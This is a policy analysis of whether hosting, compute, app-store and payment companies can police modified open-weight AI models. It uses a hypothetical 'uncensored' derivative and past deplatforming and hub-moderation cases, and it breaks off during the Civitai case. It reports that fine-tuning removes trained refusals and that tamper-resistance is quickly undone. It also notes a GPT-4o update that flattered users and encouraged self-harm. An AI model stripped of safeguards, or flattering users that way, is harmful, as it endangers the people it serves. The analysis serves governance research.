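# Cloud providers, model hubs and app stores as enforcers of safety rules for open-weight AI models

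## Open-weight models and the companies that store, run and distribute them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1 are examples, and OpenAI published two such models in August 2025. Many people who use these models never handle the weights themselves and depend on other companies: sites that store model files, data centres that rent out processors, services that run a model and return its answers, app stores, and the payment firms these businesses need.

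A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Regulators and researchers have therefore started to look at the companies that store, run and distribute these models. In 2026, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the European Commission was examining findings about Hugging Face, the main site for model files. The findings concerned access to tools that can generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent). In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement one.

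### What publishing the weights allows

A model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large language model, that determine its output for a given input. They are set during training, which accounts for much of the cost of developing a model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, puts the cost of developing leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending as a file.

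Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often hold back the training data and the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The weights are still enough to let them change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected data. The result, a fine-tuned derivative, is often an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour when a user loads the two together. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) observes that such lightweight methods let individuals build and release their own models.

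The freedom to modify open-weight models and run them locally is useful. Bengio and colleagues mention models that developers have adapted to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking, and users who keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the same freedom also lets people make models that no longer refuse harmful requests, which uploaders advertise as "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. It also reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

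### Why a developer cannot take a model back

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sends users only the outputs, so it can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it for what, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal. Casper and colleagues contrast closed and open-weight models with two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. It could publish a corrected version, but anyone with a copy of the old one could keep using it.

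New safeguards fail to reach existing copies for a similar reason. Closed models rely partly on separate software that screens requests and answers, but a person who runs a private copy of an open-weight model can leave that software out. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but determined retraining can still remove them. Casper and colleagues conclude that tamper-resistance can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. Current methods do not yet achieve even that, since the UK AI Security Institute finds that a user can undo them within minutes. According to Bengio and colleagues, keeping harmful material out of the training data works about ten times better than defences added afterwards, but a developer can only do that before release.

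Bengio and colleagues identify hosting platforms as one place to act. Under their terms of service, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove models that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues expect removal to be a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The effect of removal therefore depends on how many would-be misusers are casual, and their paper gives no estimate of that number.

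The answer matters more as the models improve. In February 2026, the same report put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted a Chinese turn towards closed models since early 2025, but that the open releases have continued.

### One derivative on its way to a phone

To see which companies handle a modified model, suppose a laboratory publishes a language model named Heron under a licence that forbids using it for harassment or malware. A hobbyist who writes crime fiction finds that Heron refuses to write violent scenes and decides to retrain it.

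The hobbyist first needs the model file. A model hub is a site where users upload and download models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes Hugging Face, which holds more than 2 million models, as the primary hub worldwide since 2019. Heron's developer has gated the model, so it stays listed but users must identify themselves and accept terms before they download it. Exoscale, a cloud company, tells customers in its guide *Deploy a Gated Model* to create a Hugging Face account, accept the licence on the model's page and generate an access token.

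The hobbyist next rents processors from a compute provider. The provider sees a customer, a payment and some hours of use, but in an ordinary rental it does not look at what the customer trains. If the hobbyist makes only an adapter, a good home computer may be enough, and then no compute provider is involved.

The hobbyist uploads the result to the hub as "Night Heron", with the word "uncensored" in the description. The hub is the first company other than the developer to hold both the altered file and a public statement of what it is for. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), the company may remove content at its sole discretion if it has a concern, and may close an account with or without cause or notice. Its content policy, reproduced by an outside archive in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, also lets it disable access to a file. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging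 Face may unrank Content* (2026), the hub can also make a model less visible without removing it.

These powers have two limits. By making Night Heron public, the hobbyist has given every other user of the hub a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to copy, adapt and redistribute it there, and Hugging Face does not promise to delete other users' copies when it closes an account. The hub's routine file check is also narrow. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes a scan for malicious code that could damage the downloader's device. A model that will write malware on request can pass such a scan if its own files contain no malicious code.

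A small company now builds a companion app on Night Heron. Phones are too weak to run the model well, so the company pays for hosted inference, in which a provider runs the model on its own machines and users get the outputs without downloading it. Every prompt and answer now passes through the provider's hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) documents that Google's Vertex AI platform keeps prompts and responses for 60 days for designated models, and runs its own classifier for suspected child sexual abuse images on pictures that users send to Anthropic's models there. Those models are closed, but a host running Night Heron would have the same access to prompts and responses. The host can also be subject to a government that has no authority over the developer. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes American infrastructure as a platform on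 which Chinese models spread.

Finally, the developer submits the app to an app store, whose reviewers see the program and its listing. The model runs on a server elsewhere, and the store may never learn which model the app uses.

Payment firms serve nearly all the companies that store, run or distribute open-weight models. They never handle the model files, but they have leverage over businesses that depend on card payments. In 2025, pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a hub best known for image models, to ban models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users then copied the banned models to Hugging Face.

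The table sets out what each company's position makes possible. A particular contract, or privacy law, may allow it less.

| Stage | Who provides the service | What that company can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting Heron | Model hub | Account, acceptance of the licence, which file the user takes | Refuse the download, close the account |
| Fine-tuning | Compute provider | Account, payment, amount and length of processor use; ordinarily not the data or the new weights | Refuse the customer, limit capacity, delete stored files, close the account |
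| Publishing Night Heron | Model hub | Account, the file, its description, number of downloads | Refuse, gate, delist or delete the model, close the account |
| Hosted inference | Hub, general cloud or specialist host | Account, payment, the model, prompts and outputs | Refuse to run the model, filter requests, end the service, close the account |
| Phone app | App store | Developer's account, the app and its listing, purchases through the store; ordinarily not prompts or outputs | Refuse, delist or remove the app, close the developer's account |
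| Payment, at any stage | Card networks and payment processors | The merchant, amounts, disputes, the merchant's public pages | Refuse the merchant, set conditions, end the service; no access to the file |

Each row is a possible enforcement point, a company that can make a rule effective against someone else's model or app by refusing service. One company can appear in several rows. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how Hugging Face grew between 2018 and 2023 from a file store into a platform for training, inference and deployment. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, has bought Hugging Face. A company with several roles can see more of how a derivative model is stored, run and distributed, and can stop more of that activity with one decision. What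 it can see still depends on how it built each service. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) reports that developers can publish an app on Hugging Face or ModelScope by giving the platform source code to build, whereas Replicate has them build the package themselves and upload it.

Only the first three rows of the table apply to someone who downloads Night Heron and runs it at home. *Beyond Training* finds no shared means of monitoring such use. Local users still need a place to download models in formats their software can load, and *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face as approaching an "obligatory passage point" for them. A hub can therefore affect even people who don't want to use any provider, but only until they have downloaded the model.

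### Where the rules come from and what they aim at

A safety norm is a rule about what a model may be built or offered to do. Night Heron could be subject to a law, Heron's licence and each provider's rules, and these work differently.

Legal bans bind people whether or not they have agreed to anything, and courts or regulators enforce them. Licence terms come from the developer. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies ethical restrictions in such terms, which developers expect to carry over to derivatives. Heron's ban on harassment should thus also apply to Night Heron and whatever others make from it. Enforcement is less certain. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. A provider's own rules bind only its customers,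 but the provider can enforce them on its own machines without a court order. Hugging Face, for instance, tells uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to the text archived by ConductAtlas.

The law, a model's licence and a provider's own rules can forbid different things. Night Heron, for example, may be legal where its maker lives and allowed by the hub, but using it for harassment could still breach Heron's licence. A provider may end up enforcing any of the three, because a court has ordered a removal, a licensor has complained or its own staff have applied its rules.

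Rules also differ in whether they target the model, a service that runs it, or a person's conduct. Deleting Night Heron's weights from a hub removes the model for both the novelist and the blackmailer, so the hub has to judge what anyone could do with it. Action against a running service, such as the companion app, can be based on what the service sells and produces, and it leaves the weights in place. Action against a person's conduct is the narrowest. An inference host can close the account of someone who uses Night Heron to threaten an ex-partner without affecting other customers, but it must first see the prompts or receive a complaint. If that person runs a downloaded copy at home, there is no host to keep logs or close an account.

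### Whether they can, and whether they should

The debate is largely about whether these companies can enforce safety norms on modified open models, at least enough to make misuse noticeably harder, and whether they should, given that a private firm would often choose the rule, decide whether someone had broken it and impose the penalty.

Case reports show that a company could act and often why it did. They include infrastructure deplatforming, in which suppliers cut off a whole site or app by withdrawing hosting, security, payment or distribution. Reporters write about disputes, so these cases are a poor guide to how often companies act quietly or do nothing. Measurements taken after a removal are better evidence of its effect because they can detect displacement, in which material or users return through another provider, though researchers mostly see only the displacement that happens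 in public. Counts and audits show what a hub still offers, but they depend heavily on uploaders' labels and can miss a derivative with a bland name.

Other evidence concerns what a provider could know. Researchers can test a detection method on a set of altered models, but recognising them in a test is easier than on a busy hub. Conclusions about what compute providers might notice come mostly from reasoning about how data centres operate and about proposals such as customer checks.

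Legal texts are relevant to both questions. They set out what a company must do, what it may do and what it owes the person it acts against, such as a statement of reasons, but they do not show whether companies comply. Arguments about legitimacy address whether companies should enforce at all. They concern who may set the rule, how mistakes harm the novelist as well as the blackmailer's victim, and whether officials are using a company to get a result they could not lawfully order.

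## Case reports: websites cut off by hosting and security companies

The best-documented cases of infrastructure deplatforming involve websites. A public website depends on several suppliers. A host stores the pages and runs the site's software, and domain-name companies let browsers find the site. Traffic often passes through a security company before reaching the host, mainly to absorb distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many hijacked computers flood a site with requests until it stops responding. A controversial site that loses one of these suppliers can go offline until it finds a replacement. Suppliers withdrew in five well-known disputes between 2010 and 2022.

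### WikiLeaks, 2010

Amazon removed WikiLeaks from its cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), on Wednesday 1 December 2010, while the site was releasing some 250,000 classified US documents. A January 2021 history of such cut-offs by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes an Associated Press report that congressional staff had started asking Amazon about its relationship with WikiLeaks. Tableau Software, whose tools WikiLeaks used to chart diplomatic cables, also withdrew that Wednesday. The company that served the site's domain name followed late on Thursday, saying that cyberattacks on WikiLeaks threatened its other clients.

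Amazon explained its decision only after the removal, when it denied acting because of a government inquiry or the cyberattacks and cited its terms of service, according to Agence France-Presse's *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). The terms required customers to control all the rights to their content and to ensure that it did not injure anyone. Amazon argued that WikiLeaks plainly did not own the documents and could not have redacted so many of them carefully enough to protect innocent people. The order of events is consistent with political pressure, but the terms gave Amazon grounds to act without it, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

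Amazon's statement, which Boing Boing reproduced in *Amazon* (2010), mentioned no warning and no way to appeal. It described AWS as a self-service business that does not screen customers in advance, so Amazon would normally apply its terms only after a site was running.

WikiLeaks was offline for several hours after losing its domain name, then returned under a Swiss one. According to Cato, it also moved to a Swedish host. Donations were harder to restore, because Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America refused to handle them. WikiLeaks began accepting Bitcoin the following June.

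### The Daily Stormer, 2017, and 8chan, 2019

In August 2017 the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer published an article attacking Heather Heyer, who had died during the Charlottesville rally. GoDaddy gave the site 24 hours to find another provider, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Cloudflare Removes Neo-Nazi Site From DDoS Mitigation Service*. Google also cut the site off, and Cloudflare, the site's security provider, did the same on 16 August.

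In *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, cited a clause that let the company end service "at our sole discretion". He wrote that the tipping point was a claim by the site's team that Cloudflare secretly supported their ideology. He told staff more bluntly that he'd "had enough", in an email quoted in New America's *Toeing the Line Between Censorship and Content Moderation* (2017).

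Prince then spent most of the public post arguing against the power Cloudflare had just used. To Prince, due process meant that people can know the rules of a system they take part in, and that decisions are public and not arbitrary. A sole-discretion clause does not meet that standard, because customers cannot tell from it what to avoid. Prince thought that courts, legislators and law enforcement, not companies, had the legitimacy to restrict content.

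Some worries were more practical. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to stop protecting the site so that they could knock it offline, which would have let attackers decide what stayed on the internet. Cloudflare had also stated in its transparency reports since 2013 that it had never dropped a customer under political pressure. Prince expected that governments would now be a little harder to refuse.

The Daily Stormer was soon back online. Two years later, Prince wrote in *Terminating Service for 8Chan* that it had returned through a competitor that advertised its refusal to respond to legal process. The site boasted that it had more readers than ever.

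That second post followed a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, in August 2019. The suspected gunman appeared to have posted a screed on 8chan, a largely unmoderated forum, just before the attack. Cloudflare told 8chan that its service would end at midnight the same day. Prince conceded that the forum might not have broken the letter of the law. He cited no clause in Cloudflare's terms, but said the company would not serve platforms that had directly inspired tragic events and were "lawless by design". According to TechCentral, Amazon encouraged its own customers to drop support for 8chan.

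8chan went offline early on Monday, as CRN reported in *Cloudflare Cuts Service For 'Cesspool Of Hate' 8Chan After El Paso Shooting*. Prince predicted it would come back, writing that "we've solved our own problem, but we haven't solved the Internet's". Axios' *Parler shows signs of life* names Epik, a domain registrar, as the company that revived both 8chan and the Daily Stormer.

### Parler, 2021

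Parler was a lightly moderated social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. Its case is the best documented of the five, because a lawsuit and a letter from two members of Congress led the companies to explain their actions in writing.

Amazon, which hosted Parler, began sending it complaints weeks before Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the first letter, dated 17 November 2020, Amazon asked about two violent posts, according to Axios' *Amazon says violent posts prompted Parler shutdown* (2021). Within four days of the attack, Parler had lost its hosting and its place in both main app stores.

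Apple wrote to Parler on 8 January and gave it 24 hours to remove violent posts and explain how it would improve moderation. In a later letter to the two lawmakers, Apple (2021) cited a guideline against objectionable content and another that requires apps to filter user posts, handle reports and block abusive users. Apple judged Parler's answer insufficient and removed the app from the store on 9 January, after its review team and two internal boards agreed to do so.

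Google had already removed Parler from the Play Store on 8 January, under a similar policy on user-generated content. The Office of Senator Mike Lee, in *Sen. Lee, Rep. Buck Question Big Tech CEOs on Actions Against Parler* (2021), complained that Google gave Parler no chance to fix the problem. Google (2021) replied that it had warned Parler, but did not say when in its letter. It added that developers can appeal or submit a compliant version, and that Parler's ban was not permanent.

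Amazon told Parler on 9 January that hosting would stop just before midnight the next day. In its notice, attached to Amazon Web Services' *Response to Congress Letter re Parler Suspension* (2021), Amazon cited 98 reported posts that encouraged violence, many of them still online, and dismissed Parler's plan to moderate with volunteers. It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it. A suspended customer can send Amazon further information, but the Trust & Safety team that considers it also handles the original complaints.

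All three companies denied coordinating, but one refusal could still lead to another. Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told Fox News that vendors would not work with Parler if Apple and Google did not approve of it (The Desk, 2021). Matze said Parler had lost the payment firm Stripe, the messaging services Twilio and Slack, and a database from ScyllaDB (Reuters, *Parler CEO says social media app, favored by Trump supporters, may not*). Twilio and ScyllaDB confirmed that they had acted over violent content. At least six large hosts reportedly turned Parler away (Competition Policy International, *Parler Drops Antitrust Suit Against Amazon*).

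Parler sued Amazon on 11 January and asked for an order restoring its hosting during the case. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused on 21 January in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). To get the order, Parler had to show that it was likely to succeed on the merits, that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that fairness between the parties and the public interest favoured granting it.

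Parler's contract claim rested on a clause that gave either side 30 days to cure a material breach. This clause gave Parler little protection because the next one let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and Amazon could suspend any customer in breach. Parler did not deny that some posts broke Amazon's rules, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

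Parler also alleged that Amazon had conspired to favour Twitter. The court found no evidence of an agreement and noted that Amazon did not yet host Twitter's main service. A third claim, that Amazon had wrongly interfered with Parler's business, failed because the court saw no sign of an improper purpose. The court also rejected any suggestion that the public interest favoured making Amazon host violent content so soon after the riot.

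The ruling was provisional, and the judge, Barbara Rothstein, did not dismiss Parler's claims. Parler had not raised the First Amendment, which restrains governments, not private companies. In March Parler dropped the federal suit and sued again in state court for defamation and breach of contract, according to The Hill's *Parler drops federal lawsuit against Amazon, files in state court*.

By then the site was running again, having returned on 15 February through SkySilk, a small host near Los Angeles. However, WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* describes it as slow and closed to new users. Apple's store took the app back in May, with some posts hidden in the iPhone version. Parler kept those posts available on the web and on Android, according to *Parler returns to Apple App Store with some content excluded* (Lyons, 2021). Google reinstated the app in September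 2022, after Parler added more moderation (Axios, *Google brings Parler back to Google Play Store*, 2022). Parler went offline again in April 2023 after a sale to new owners, who were planning a relaunch that December (Associated Press, 2023).

### Kiwi Farms, 2022

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose users organise harassment, especially of transgender people. In August 2022 Clara Sorrenti, a transgender streamer, began a campaign to make Cloudflare drop the forum (Associated Press, 2022). Cloudflare protected it from cyberattacks but did not host it.

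At first Cloudflare refused. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, published on 31 August, Prince and Starzak set out different rules for different services. They accepted an obligation to restrict harmful material that Cloudflare hosts. They compared protection against cyberattacks to a telephone line or a fire department, which serves people regardless of their opinions. Cloudflare would end that protection for sanctioned customers or content illegal in the United States, and it would follow court orders.

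Prince and Starzak also looked back on Cloudflare's decisions to terminate service to the Daily Stormer and 8chan, and concluded that the company should not have that power. After both terminations, Cloudflare saw what they call a dramatic increase in requests from authoritarian governments to drop human rights organisations. The governments often quoted Cloudflare's own justification back to it. Prince and Starzak give no figures, but the company had little reason to invent evidence against its own past decisions.

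Three days later Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) describes threats that had escalated over 48 hours into an "immediate threat to human life". The company had reported them to law enforcement in several jurisdictions, but judged that the danger was growing faster than the authorities were responding. It did not cite any clause in its terms. It insisted that its policy had not changed and that the block should not be treated as a precedent, and it called for an emergency procedure through which infrastructure companies could work with legal authorities.

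Cloudflare said it had not acted directly because of the campaign, but it also said the forum's threats had grown as the campaign grew, so the two causes are hard to separate. Initial Charge (2022), a personal blog, reproduced a message in which the writer, apparently the forum's operator, complained of a "vague suspension notice" and a decision made without any discussion.

*Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) uses posts on the Kiwi Farms forum and its Telegram channel to trace what the site's operator did next. Kiwi Farms briefly used DDoS-Guard, a Russian security company, which also dropped it under pressure. The operator then spread servers over several countries, placed other machines in front of them to filter incoming traffic, and wrote a replacement for Cloudflare's protection.

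The campaign then targeted the large networks that carry traffic between internet providers. According to the operator, several of them blocked routes to the forum in December 2022 but had stopped by mid-January. When Cloudflare had a worldwide outage in November 2025, Kiwi Farms stayed online. Yen thinks a single determined operator had learned to do without the supplier that campaigners had chosen as a chokepoint, but does not conclude that the block backfired, since the forum had lost traffic and its new system was fragile.

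| Site | Trigger | Who acted, in order | Rule cited | Notice | Appeal | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks, 2010 | Release of classified US documents | Amazon and Tableau, then the domain-name company; payment firms also refused | Amazon: customer must hold rights to content, which must not injure anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Within days, on a Swiss domain and a Swedish host |
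| Daily Stormer, 2017 | Article about Heather Heyer; for Cloudflare, a claim of secret support | GoDaddy, Google, Cloudflare | Cloudflare: sole discretion | GoDaddy: 24 hours; Cloudflare: none mentioned | None mentioned | Soon, through a competitor of Cloudflare |
| 8chan, 2019 | El Paso shooting | Cloudflare | No clause; "lawless by design" | Same day | None mentioned | Yes, with help from Epik |
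| Parler, 2021 | Violent posts and the attack on the Capitol | Google, Apple, Amazon, then other suppliers | Rules on violent content and moderation | Apple: 24 hours; Google: disputed; Amazon: about a day, after weeks of complaints | Apple and Google: internal appeals; Amazon: same team | New host after five weeks; Apple in May 2021, Google in September 2022 |
| Kiwi Farms, 2022 | Escalating threats during a pressure campaign | Cloudflare, DDoS-Guard, then several network carriers | No clause; emergency threat to life | Vague, according to the operator | None mentioned | Yes, on infrastructure run by its operator |

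### Critics and defenders

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to these cut-offs even when it despised the site. In 2017 it called the action against the Daily Stormer a dangerous precedent (Morris, 2017, *Daily Stormer Takedown Is 'Dangerous' for Free Speech, Says Electronic Frontier Foundation*). After Parler's removal, EFF argued that every website relies on several infrastructure companies, so a speaker has to satisfy all their rules, including those of companies the speaker has never heard of. It also argued that these companies are badly placed to judge complaints, because dropping a customer is cheaper than examining what its users posted. EFF had seen large websites go offline over a single document.

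EFF also expected the tactic to hurt people with less power than Trump's supporters. It cited Zoom's 2020 refusal to host a university event with the Palestinian activist Leila Khaled. After the Kiwi Farms decision, it also cited Switter, a social network for sex workers that Cloudflare had dropped in 2018 because of a new anti-trafficking law. Few people outside the network noticed that case. EFF advised companies that could not answer questions about proportionality, transparency and appeals to focus on running reliable services.

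The companies first answered that they may choose their customers. Prince wrote in 2019 that the First Amendment was relevant to Cloudflare only because it protected that choice, and EFF agreed that US law gives private companies a strong right to refuse customers. Some critics of Cloudflare thought it had a duty to use that right. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* said that continuing to protect the forum arguably made Cloudflare complicit in what the forum's users did to their targets.

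Amazon also answered that Parler could run its own data centre, put its own machines in somebody else's or hire another provider. By April 2021 Parler had been online for months without Amazon. The chief executive of SkySilk, Parler's new host, said the company did not condone hate but defended "the right to private judgment", according to Turton (2021), in *Parler Is Back Online, Running On Cloud Hosting Provider SkySilk*. Amazon was right that Parler could move, but the move took five weeks and followed several refusals.

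When a banned site can easily find another supplier, a mistaken ban does less harm, but a justified ban also achieves less. Cato's history distinguishes refusal by a private company, after which a niche provider can still take the site, from government pressure, which can close off the niche providers as well.

### How much five cases can show

The five sites became famous because they were extreme and fought back, and the companies' figures suggest such cases are unusual. Amazon told the two lawmakers that in 2020 it reviewed thousands of abuse reports and acted against content or resources linked to about 75 accounts, excluding spam, malware and phishing. It terminated no customer over content that year. Google had issued warnings for or removed nearly 1,500 apps under the policy it applied to Parler, and most developers fixed the problem promptly. Apple rejected about 30,000 apps in 2020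 under the two guidelines it cited and eventually approved most of them.

So most enforcement ends with the customer quietly complying. The famous cases involve customers who would not or could not comply, so banned services probably come back less often than those cases suggest. Yen similarly notes that the operator of Kiwi Farms had skills and determination that most site owners lack.

The cases also lack a comparison. Nobody knows how many people would have read the Daily Stormer if Cloudflare had kept it, or whether a network like Parler would have moderated better under threat than after removal. Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. Amazon and Cloudflare wrote their statements to justify themselves, and the Daily Stormer's boast about its readership is no more reliable. The cases show only that these companies could take a large site offline within a day or two, and that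 their contracts let them do it.

### From a website to a downloaded model

Parler lost its place in Apple's app store and its Amazon hosting within two days. BuzzFeed News explained at the time that people who already had the iPhone app could still open it after Apple's ban, although Apple would no longer deliver updates. Amazon's suspension, however, stopped the service for everyone, because the app was useless without a server to supply the posts. Suppliers have power over a website because it needs continuous service. They can withdraw at any time, and the site then has to find a substitute.

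A downloaded model doesn't need a hosting or security company. If a hub deletes Night Heron, the fictional "uncensored" model from the previous section, people who have a copy keep it, just as iPhone users who had installed Parler kept the app when Apple removed it from the App Store. Unlike the Parler app, their copy works without a server.

The companion app built on Night Heron is closer to Parler because it relies on hosted inference, so the provider can shut it down for all its users at once. Its owner would probably recover faster than Parler, whose chief executive expected to "rebuild from scratch", because the owner can give the same model file to another host. The owner would still have to find a host willing to run it, which was also Parler's main difficulty.

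A deleted model can also return without its maker's help, because anyone who has downloaded a model such as Night Heron can upload it elsewhere, under another name if necessary. Kiwi Farms, by contrast, survived because one operator spent months rebuilding it, and the forum might have disappeared if that person had given up.

The objections to infrastructure deplatforming also apply unevenly to open-weight models. A model hub stores the files it distributes, so it counts as a host under Cloudflare's distinction, and even Prince and Starzak accepted that hosts have a duty to act. EFF's complaint about imprecision is weaker for hubs because they can delete one model and leave the uploader's other work alone. The complaint applies fully when a payment firm threatens an entire hub, as happened to Civitai.

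Advance notice of removal is harder to get right for a file than for a website. People rushed to install Parler on the Saturday when they expected Apple to ban it, making it the most downloaded free app, but those copies were of little use once Amazon stopped hosting the service. If a model hub gave a day's public warning before deleting a model, people could download copies that would keep working. The hub could avoid this by blocking downloads first, then hearing the uploader's objections before deciding whether to delete the file.

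## Case reports: how model hubs have acted on uploaded models

Gorwa and Veale (2024) argue in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* that it is unusually hard for a model hub to decide whether an uploaded model breaks a rule, because a model is both content and an open-ended tool.

A model is content in the sense that people can extract information from it. GPT-J, an open-weight language model, can reproduce at least 1% of its training data. Other models produce new but recognisable material, such as a real person's voice saying words that person never said. A moderator who opens the model file sees only numbers. A model is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never considered. A moderator can find a violation in a photograph by looking at it, but nobody can inspect a language model for everything a user might do with it.

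A hub could judge a model by what the uploader says or implies it is for (intended use), wait for evidence that people have misused it (realised use), or act on what it is capable of (potential use). Gorwa and Veale compare these approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use is the easiest to judge, because a moderator can read the model's title and description. Judging realised use requires following events outside the hub, and judging potential use requires testing the model.

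### GPT-4chan on Hugging Face, 2022

On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model called GPT-4chan. Kilcher had fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for racism and extremism, and bots running the model had written over 30,000 posts there. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a widget on its page.

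Hugging Face had no content policy at the time, only a clause in its terms that let it remove anything that concerned it. Its staff worked out what to do in public, on the model's own page. In the first thread there, *Decision to Post*, a user called KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the bots post unfiltered. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted people to have to apply for access, as they do for sensitive medical datasets. Kilcher asked critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible but older, freely available models did not.

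Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but said the model could stay. The company had required clear warnings about the model's problems on its page and in the video, and had required the widget to be off so that the hub was not making the model easier to use. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study parts of the web that were already in the training data of large models. He also mentioned that it had outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

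The benchmark result was a weak reason. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part of the test. GPT-4chan probably scored slightly higher only because retraining had made its answers more random. A hub that weighs research value against harm has to catch such errors within days, while people are downloading the file.

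Users in KCramer's thread also doubted that turning off the widget would achieve much. One wrote that the main danger was automated posting by someone who had the weights. Hugging Face then rushed out a gating feature it had been developing and applied it to GPT-4chan. Soon afterwards it blocked all downloads. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT 4chan the worst AI ever*, the company said it "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would restrict the model to research.

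By then people had downloaded GPT-4chan more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but gating was not ready yet. A Hugging Face employee later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Delaying publication would have been more effective than any of the later steps, but a hub can ask for a delay only if the uploader contacts it first.

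That August, Hugging Face published a content policy with clear rules for comments and discussions but none for models. In June 2023 it rewrote the policy to cover models too. Its staff would now consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

### GitHub, deepfakes and exploit code

GitHub, the software-sharing site that Microsoft bought in 2018, faced similar decisions before Hugging Face did. Gorwa and Veale describe two deepfake projects that GitHub treated differently. One was a tool for putting one person's face on another person in a video. Its developers wrote that it was not for "inappropriate content", though some contributed under anonymous accounts, which is unusual on GitHub. In 2018 GitHub apparently started requiring users to log in to download the tool, and it dropped that requirement in 2019.

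The other project was DeepNude, a 2019 app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Its creator withdrew it after an outcry, but other people reverse-engineered the model and put it on GitHub. After users reported their projects, GitHub disabled them, citing its rules against sexually obscene content.

People could use either tool to make fake sexual images of a real person. The face-swapping tool also had uses in satire and entertainment, while DeepNude had essentially one purpose, which is the most likely reason for the difference. The rule was a poor fit because it banned posting pornography, and a model that produces pornography is not itself a pornographic image. By August 2023 GitHub had a broader rule against content "associated with sexual exploitation or abuse". That wording can cover a tool, but it doesn't specify whether to judge the tool by its purpose, its actual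 use or its capability. Several DeepNude copies were still on the site that autumn.

In 2021 GitHub removed a researcher's code demonstrating flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server program. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws. Security researchers objected that it is normal to publish such code once a fix is available, and some suspected GitHub of protecting a product of Microsoft, its owner. GitHub then drafted a rule against tools that support ongoing attacks, invited comments, and adopted a narrower version.

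GitHub now explicitly allows dual-use content, meaning material that serves both attackers and defenders, and assumes that the people who post it have good intentions. It may restrict such content "in rare cases of very widespread abuse" to disrupt an ongoing attack. Because restriction depends on actual abuse, the policy protects researchers well, but GitHub can act only after an attack has begun and it has learned of the abuse.

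### Civitai's ban on models of real people, 2025

Civitai opened in late 2022 with terms of service that its staff said they had copied from a standard hosting agreement. In 2023 it adopted a rule that let users publish models of real people but not show those people in "any mature or suggestive context". Pictures of them had to meet a "conservative high school dress code".

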